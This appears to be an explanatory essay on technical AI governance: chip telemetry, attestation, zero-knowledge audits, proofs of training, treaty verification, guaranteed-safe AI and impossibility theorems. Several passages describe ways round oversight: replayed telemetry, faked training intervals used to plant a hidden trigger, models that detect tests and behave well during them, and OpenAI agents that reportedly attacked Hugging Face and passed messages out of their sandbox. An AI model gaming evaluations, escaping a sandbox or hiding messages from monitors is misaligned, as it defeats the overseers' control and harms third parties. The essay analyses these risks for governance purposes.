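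A regulator might be able to detect hidden training without a probe, by using readings such as power and temperature that chips already report about once a second. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) applied a classifier to these readings in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. It averaged 98.2 per cent accuracy across 20 families of disguise, but only 42.6 per cent on the hardest. The larger problem is that the operator's own software reads the sensors, so a dishonest operator could record the readings from an innocent job and replay them while training a forbidden model. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, explores whether a verifier could infer how busy a chip is from small delays in its calculations and memory, without trusting the chip or the computer that controls it.

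An auditor who owns the probe avoids forged readings but needs access to the building and probably a permanent presence there. It is also uncertain how well the results carry over to a large data centre, since Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip and models of at most 21 billion weights. A classifier that labels each five-second period with 97 per cent accuracy would make about 500 mistakes per chip per day, because a day has 17,280 such periods. A regulator would therefore have to combine many readings before accusing anyone. It would also need to know how many chips were working on the same run, because most training is legal.

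### Limits built into chips

Chips could also enforce rules themselves. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. One idea that Sastry and colleagues discuss is to limit the speed of the connections between chips, so that a small group can work together but a very large one cannot do so efficiently. Another is to require several parties to approve a risky training run before the chips will carry it out. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these mechanisms would be desirable.

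Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before operating, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The Chip Security Act would only help officials find smuggled chips, whereas a licence requirement could make them useless to smugglers. The requirement would also give whoever issues the licences power over every customer.

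These limits apply to quantities of computing, and none requires the chip to recognise a dangerous model. A limit on connections would stop a large run whether it would produce a medical tool or a cyberweapon.

### Proving a test result without revealing the model

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses at least 98 per cent of a regulator's dangerous requests. The regulator wants to check the claim, but the developer does not want to hand over the weights. They could proceed as follows.

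1. The developer runs the weights, together with a secret random number, through a mathematical function that produces a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. A common type is 32 bytes long however large the model is. Nobody can feasibly recover the weights from it or find different weights with the same fingerprint.
2. An auditor then supplies 1,000 test requests. The developer has already committed itself to one set of weights, so it cannot train the model to pass these particular tests.
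3. The developer runs the model on the requests, and an agreed program counts the refusals. If another AI model judges the answers, that model needs a fingerprint too.
4. The developer provides evidence that the weights behind the fingerprint produced this score. The evidence may be a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing else about the weights, or an attestation, which is a statement signed by trusted hardware.
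5. When a customer later uses the model, the service provides the same kind of evidence that its answers come from weights with the published fingerprint.

The fifth step guards against a company that submits a careful model for testing but serves a different one to its customers. Checking every answer might be too expensive, but a sample can be enough. If the company uses the wrong model for 5 per cent of answers and customers check 100 at random, the chance that all 100 pass is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The company must not know in advance which answers customers will check.

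A zero-knowledge proof may seem impossible, since the checker neither sees the weights nor repeats the calculation. Part of the explanation is that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Running a neural network consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers. If *A* and *B* each have 10,000 rows and columns, calculating *C* = *AB* in the ordinary way takes 10¹² multiplications. Someone who wants to check *C* can choose a random list of numbers *r* and test whether

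*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

This takes 3 × 10⁸ multiplications, over 3,000 times fewer. If any entry in *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, as long as the checker draws *r* from a large enough range. A proof system uses broadly similar random checks on mathematically sealed versions of the numbers, so the checker learns that the equation holds without seeing *A* or *B*.

The developer has to put every step of the model's calculation into a form that the proof system can handle, which takes far more computing than running the model. The extra computing grows with the size of the model, so it is greatest for the frontier models that regulators care about most.

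### Attestation and proofs of training

Attestation takes much less computing, because the chip runs the model normally and then signs a statement about what it did. In Fleet Intelligence, software collects measurements of a chip's firmware (its built-in software) and configuration, and the chip signs them with a key that can be traced back to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs once a day or on request.

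A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, but not which AI model it is running. For the audit above, trusted software would also have to calculate the fingerprint of the weights as the chip loaded them and include it in the signed statement. The auditor would then have to trust that software and Nvidia, and assume that nobody had extracted the chip's key.

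A proof of training supports claims about how a model got its weights. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves copies of the model throughout training and records the data used between one copy and the next. A verifier repeats the training between some of these copies and checks that the results match. Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators could use this to confirm how much compute a training run used and which data centre it ran in.

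Repeating 60 of 1,000 training intervals would take about 6 per cent of the original compute. If the developer had faked 50 intervals, the verifier would have a more than 95 per cent chance of repeating at least one of them. But if the developer had faked only one, perhaps to plant a hidden trigger in the model, the verifier would miss it 94 per cent of the time.

| Method | What it can establish | What the checker has to trust | Main cost |
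|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | A model with a given fingerprint produced certain answers or a score | The mathematics and the proof software | Much more computing than running the model |
| Attestation | A genuine chip ran approved software, which can include a model with a given fingerprint | The manufacturer, the chip's key and the approved software | Suitable chips and secure software |
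| Proof of training | The declared data and method produced the weights | That the intervals it did not repeat were honest too | Storing copies of the model and repeating part of the training |

A developer that distrusts the auditor will prefer a zero-knowledge proof or attestation, because a proof of training usually exposes the developer's data and methods. For a frontier model, attestation looks the most practical of the three for now, although it requires the most trust in a single company.

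### What a valid proof leaves open

All three methods let a company convince others of a fact while keeping part of it secret. The company learns nothing new about the model from them. In the example, the proof would show that the model refused 98 per cent of 1,000 requests, but not that those requests measure safety. The proof would still be valid if the model had detected the test and behaved unusually well.

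A fingerprint also changes completely if a single weight out of 400 billion changes, so it cannot distinguish a trivial correction from dangerous retraining. Developers update their models often, and each new version would need new proofs. A fingerprint of the weights alone might not distinguish Claude Fable 5.1 from Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. A useful fingerprint would also have to cover the instructions, filters and tools.

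A verifier who repeats a training run will get slightly different weights even when everyone is honest. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. In a common format with about seven significant digits, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer rounds away the 1, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different chips, and sometimes the same chip on different occasions, add numbers in different orders, and the small discrepancies build up over millions of training steps.

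The verifier therefore has to accept results that are close enough, and someone cheating can hide small changes within that margin. Fixing the order of every operation would remove the discrepancies but usually makes the work slower. Zero-knowledge systems have a related problem because they generally work with whole numbers. The developer has to convert the model first, and the version in the proof may give slightly different answers from the one customers use.

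Proofs cover only the computations that a developer declares. A developer whose 20,000 chips can perform 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days could provide flawless proofs for 70 per cent of that work and use the remaining 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to secretly train a model above the European Union's threshold. A regulator would need to account for all of the chips' time, so it would still have to count and locate the chips.

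An international register could track each chip from the factory onward, but a manufacturer might not report them all. Sastry and colleagues think large-scale cheating of this kind is unlikely. Inspectors could check for it by putting instruments on manufacturing equipment or searching for undeclared purchases of materials.

### Checking an agreement between countries

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would want to know whether the others were complying. Sastry and colleagues compare the danger of not knowing to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure in the United States to build more. They note that greater transparency could ease an AI race, but in some cases could intensify it.

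Nuclear inspectors, who have faced a similar conflict between proof and secrecy, sometimes use an "information barrier" to confirm that a warhead has its declared properties without revealing its design. A cryptographic audit would do much the same for a model. However, a warhead's declared properties are physical facts with a known meaning, whereas the parties to an AI agreement would first have to agree on which test results matter.

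Trust is harder to establish between countries than between an American regulator and an American chipmaker. China would have little reason to accept an attestation that only Nvidia can check, and the United States would be just as wary of one that only Huawei can check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a device that both sides could trust, in which a secure processor sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The chip could destroy itself if someone tried to interfere with the device or extract its key.

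Estimates of how soon such tools could be ready vary with how much new hardware they need.

| Approach | Estimated time or current state |
|---|---|
| Location checks using keys already in chips | As little as six months, according to an IAPS estimate that Transformer cites |
| The inspections, audits and other checks in Avellar and Grunewald | About a year |
| A secure device added to existing chips | One to two years to develop and another to produce and fit, according to Scher and Thiergart |
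| Major changes to chip design | Typically two to three years, according to Transformer |
| Identifying work from power use with an auditor's probe | Gargiulo and Kulp have demonstrated it on one chip |

These are estimates of engineering time. They do not include negotiating an agreement or giving each side time to attack the other's devices, which could take much longer.

Researchers generally expect to combine several methods so that a cheat has to defeat all of them. For example, Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Location checks and attestation might both depend on the same key in the chip, so a compromised key could defeat both, but an inspector using a probe to measure electric current does not need the key.

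Avellar and Grunewald suggest that governments use export controls to try out methods that could later support an agreement. This would produce evidence about smugglers' tricks and false alarms, but less about a government that controls the data centres, the network and the inspectors' visas.

### Surveillance and security

Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Chinese authorities have also questioned the security of its chips, and the company fears that foreign customers will stop trusting its products. If those customers turned to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, the United States would lose the sales and the ability to track the chips.

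Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that tracking does not require a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars interpreting the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function. A delay check shows roughly how far away a chip is, but not what data it is processing. Both points are correct for the current bill. But Foster already wants to require chips to verify a licence before they can run, so customers have some reason to suspect that tracking will lead to remote control.

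Monitoring what chips do raises a more serious privacy concern. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to work out a network's design and weights. In another attack, researchers reconstructed users' text from records of which parts of a model had processed it. An inspector's probe could therefore be used for industrial espionage. One safeguard would be a probe that takes measurements less often. The classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer measurements per second, and the sparser data would probably reveal less to a spy.

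Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from these controls, and use them only for risks serious enough to justify restrictions in advance. That would protect nearly everyone who owns a computer. But as algorithms improve, people will be able to build dangerous models with fewer chips, and governments will be tempted to extend the controls to smaller users. Sastry and colleagues suggest instead using the large, governable clusters to develop defences before dangerous capabilities spread beyond them.

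## Can a system nobody fully understands be governed?

A regulator can count chips, limit an agent's permissions and test a model's answers without understanding how the model works. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough. Some think good test results can replace understanding, and some would place most of the controls outside the model. Others want mathematical proof, and a few conclude that nobody should build very advanced AI at all.

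### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Some bioethicists draw on this history to defend opaque AI in medicine. They argue that knowledge of the body is often too incomplete to show which treatments help, but careful trials can still show it. They add that doctors' own judgement is opaque too, since doctors often cannot say exactly how they weigh a patient's age, history and other illnesses. They conclude that a hospital should choose a diagnostic system for its tested accuracy, because choosing a less accurate one whose reasoning people can follow would leave some patients undiagnosed.

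The history of medicine supports them, because plausible explanations have done a lot of harm. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from a breast with cancer, on the theory that this would stop the disease returning, until trials showed that it didn't. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial of the supplements early because the people who took them were more likely to develop cancer and die than those who didn't.

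Testing an AI system on one task doesn't show that it is safe to use for another. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated those with asthma as being at lower risk than average. The prediction was accurate, because hospitals usually send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saves many of them. A hospital could use such scores to find patients whom standard care is failing. If it used them to decide who needs intensive care, asthmatic patients would die. Defenders of opaque systems therefore want regulators to approve each system only for the tasks on which it has passed tests, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

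Other ethicists reply that a patient's health depends on what the doctor and the system do together, so a slightly less accurate system might produce better results if the doctor can check its reasoning. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes a related case for explanations produced after the fact. These only approximate how an opaque system reached its answer, but they can still make the doctor and the system more accurate as a team. Trials could settle much of this dispute by comparing patients' outcomes instead of the systems' scores.

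The comparison with medicine works much better for an AI system that reads retinal scans than for a frontier model. A drug does not act differently because it is in a trial, but models can often distinguish a test from real use. A drug also stays the same for decades, while Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026, so a year-long trial of the first would still have been running when the third came out. A general-purpose model also has no short list of uses to approve, so a regulator who allowed only tested tasks would forbid most of what people do with it.

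Drug regulators also see much more than final results. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial plans and results before and during testing. Governments generally don't get comparable information about how AI companies use their own models internally. The comparison with medicine therefore supports starting supervision well before release.

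### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out a different approach in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. Their first premise is that harm depends on context that a model often lacks. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to the targets of a fraud. A fraudster may also use AI to read the targets' public posts and choose whom to approach, and none of these tasks is malicious by itself.

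Their second premise is that people already have defences at the point where the harm would occur. Mail filters, browsers that block fake websites and staff training all work against fraudulent emails, whether a person or a model wrote them. People who run a mail filter don't have to understand the model, and the filter also works against emails written by open-weight models.

For organisations that use AI, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend ordinary safety engineering, including least privilege, circuit breakers that stop a system when it passes a set limit, and designs that let people reverse its actions. For society, they recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose nonproliferation policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI, because these rely on a single barrier.

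*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) estimates that the most capable models are at most a few months ahead of what the public can get, so restrictions can gain only that much time. It cites a time when 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and fixing software faster, and governments did not restrict access to computers. To guard against biological attacks, the paper proposes screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking access to dangerous materials.

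Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have done little of this work. That is a serious weakness, because the plan depends on schools, hospitals and small public agencies that cannot yet defend themselves well. Restricting a few AI companies is much easier than improving security in thousands of hospitals.

Harm that begins inside an AI company is a harder case. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face. No customer was using the model, so no customer's safeguards could have stopped it. This conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier claim, quoted in TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders*, that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that testing like OpenAI's had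 been normal for years, but that models had become capable enough for a failed evaluation to spill into real systems.

Regulators may already have some authority over how companies use their own AI systems internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than releasing a product. Some explicitly covered a company's use of its own system. But a regulator can use that authority only if it learns what the company is doing.

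In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor revised their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still regard the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security failure that known controls would have prevented. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also think extra money would achieve more if spent on control, which limits what an agent can do, than on alignment, which changes what it tends to do.

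This revision extends their approach into the company while keeping most of the controls outside the model. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes that control is enough without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider control solved either, and expect it to keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest in it. They are somewhat reassured that the agents' misbehaviour came to light while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. But only misbehaviour that people notice can offer this reassurance, and Hugging Face disclosed this attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

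### Proof against a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI needs theory as well as tests, and cites the history of bridges in support. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. A better theory of how structures bear loads later helped engineers reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent a decade. The paper also notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. It holds that dangerous AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. If testing alone cannot show that a system meets such standards, developers need another kind of evidence.

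Their proposal has three parts. Suppose an AI system sets the dose for an insulin pump.

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Here it would cover how blood sugar responds to insulin, meals and exercise, and how uncertain each of those effects is.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar stay below one in a million per day.
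- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Where a full proof is impossible, it might establish an upper limit on the probability of failure.

The proposal's main attraction for governing opaque systems is that people do not have to understand the AI system's weights, because the verifier can check each dose before the pump delivers it. They still have to understand the world model, the specification and the proof.

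A general-purpose assistant affects millions of people, in ways that are much harder to describe than an insulin pump's effects on one patient. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A simulator trained on data, which would be as opaque as the system it was meant to check, ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally verified against the laws of physics rank higher still.

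People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could list the ways a person might behave, without predicting which will occur, and that the verifier could check the system against all of them. This avoids an impossible forecast, but a long enough list would include using almost any useful answer for a harmful purpose, so the verifier might approve very little.

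Critics can object that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer first that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If a proof covers *n* steps, the system will meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million but only 37 per cent if ε is one in 1,000. Estimating ε is difficult when the most likely error is one that nobody has thought of.

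Their second answer is that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated plans, it would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but such a system's knowledge could be as hard to read as the rest of it. The world model would also have to include every way around a set of defences, while an attacker needs to find only one. OpenAI's agents passed messages through a service for installing software, a route that a model of their sandbox could easily have left out.

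Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down so that others can criticise them, but writing them down does not make them true. The word "guaranteed" may therefore suggest more certainty than the proof can provide.

The specification may be harder to write than the world model. Engineers can express "keep at least 100 metres from other aircraft" in mathematics, but nobody knows how to do the same for "never give harmful advice". Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring a system never to give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to read a model's beliefs, which current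 interpretability tools do not provide.

Formal proof has made progress on narrower problems. Narayanan and Kapoor note that programmers now use it to check AI-written code, a promising use because what the code should do can often be specified precisely. Yoshua Bengio co-authored the proposal, but he and colleagues concluded in 2026 that such guarantees were still out of reach for frontier models.

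### What the impossibility results establish

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot adequately predict or control AI that is more intelligent than they are. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) gives a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

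At most, this proof rules out predicting a system's exact decisions. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. Similarly, a regulator may be able to predict that a system will stay within certain limits without predicting each action. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, but expects such prediction to be most limited for superintelligent systems in unfamiliar areas.

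*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of impossibility arguments about AI, includes the claim that humanity cannot benefit from a superior intelligence and remain safely in control of it. According to the survey, the same proof would apply to any sufficiently complex agent, including humans. Societies still govern people, using laws, locks and audits that fall well short of complete control. The comparison is only partly comforting because, unlike AI systems, people work at roughly the speed of their supervisors and cannot run as hundreds of copies.

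Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, implies that no method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program will ever do some particular thing, such as sending a forbidden message. Suppose someone had such a method. They could take any program *P* that cannot send the message and write a new program that runs *P* to the end and then sends the message. The new program would send the message only if *P* finished. Applying the method to the new program would therefore reveal whether *P* finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for every program.

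Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular ones. A checker can also approve only the programs it can prove safe, which means it will reject some safe programs but never approve an unsafe one. Engineers can also restrict the design. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation and accepts inputs of limited length, so in principle someone could check every input. In practice there are too many inputs to check, but that is not because of Rice's theorem. The theorem becomes relevant again when an agent can write and run its own programs.

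Guy Katz and colleagues proved a different limit in *Reluplex* (2017). They studied networks made of ReLUs, simple units that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. Suppose a tiny network has two such units and computes

*y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, 1 − *x*).

An engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 2 when *x* is between −1 and 2. Each unit is either on or off, so there are four cases.

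| First unit | Second unit | When this happens | Value of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | *x* is below 0 | 1 − *x*, which is at most 2 |
| On | On | *x* is between 0 and 1 | 1 |
| On | Off | *x* is above 1 | *x*, which is at most 2 |
| Off | Off | Never, since *x* would have to be both below 0 and above 1 | None |

The proof covers infinitely many values of *x*, which no series of tests could do. But every extra unit doubles the number of cases, so 300 units give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete. A method that was fast for every such network could also be used to solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

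A method can still be fast for many of the networks engineers care about. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts the technique to the convolutional networks often used for images, explains that the solver can often avoid splitting the problem into cases. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. It could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could. Those networks were tiny compared with a frontier model, and engineers could state exactly what advice would be safe. One practical use of such proofs is to verify a small component placed between an opaque model and a dangerous machine.

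None of these results shows that people should not build advanced AI. That conclusion also requires that a single failure could be catastrophic enough to make imperfect control unacceptable. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky state the danger in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, a safeguard that works 99.9 per cent of the time is not good enough. But theorems about programs cannot establish how dangerous AI systems will be. Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of that danger too poorly grounded to guide policy, because forecasters have neither a useful set of similar past events nor a precise model to calculate from.

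A ban would also need technical governance. Governments would have to check that other countries had stopped, but they could do much of this by counting chips, which is an advantage over rules about how models behave. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could maintain a ban, because AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require. The concentrated supply of advanced chips is at least a partial equivalent, though better algorithms are making it less of a bottleneck.

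### Who decides what is acceptable

Some critics worry less about whether technical tools work than about the questions people neglect when they focus on those tools. They call this techno-solutionism. For example, a regulator and a company can spend months arguing over whether a classifier catches 98 or 99 per cent of harmful requests, without anyone asking who decided which requests are harmful.

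Better measurement does not determine which risks a country should accept. Suppose a verifier shows that one AI system would cause ten accidents a century that each kill 100 people, while another would cause one that kills 1,000. The expected number of deaths is the same, but no proof can show which system the country should prefer, or whether it should accept either.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the AI industry has set the terms of public debate, partly because journalists assume that the people who build the technology know best. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Technical governance can add to this problem because companies write most of the capability thresholds, run most of the tests and help choose who may use restricted models. A narrow group of experts therefore makes many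 decisions that affect everyone else.

Researchers who develop the tools have a reply. Reuel and colleagues share the critics' worry about techno-solutionism. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a safety specification should express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. Writing those criteria down also makes them easier to challenge. If a company has to state that it accepts one serious accident every thousand years, citizens can object to that figure. The public also needs a way to enforce its choices. A law against a dangerous use of AI will achieve little if nobody can tell whether companies obey it.

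This is a good reason to build the tools, but they do not ensure that the public gets a say. A company could write a specification without consulting anyone, and a proof that its system meets the specification would be just as valid. What officials can measure also influences what they regulate. Governments set thresholds in FLOP, for example, although voters presumably care about the harm a model might do. A legislature would be in a stronger position if it debated how much risk to accept, and who would bear it, before asking engineers what they can measure.
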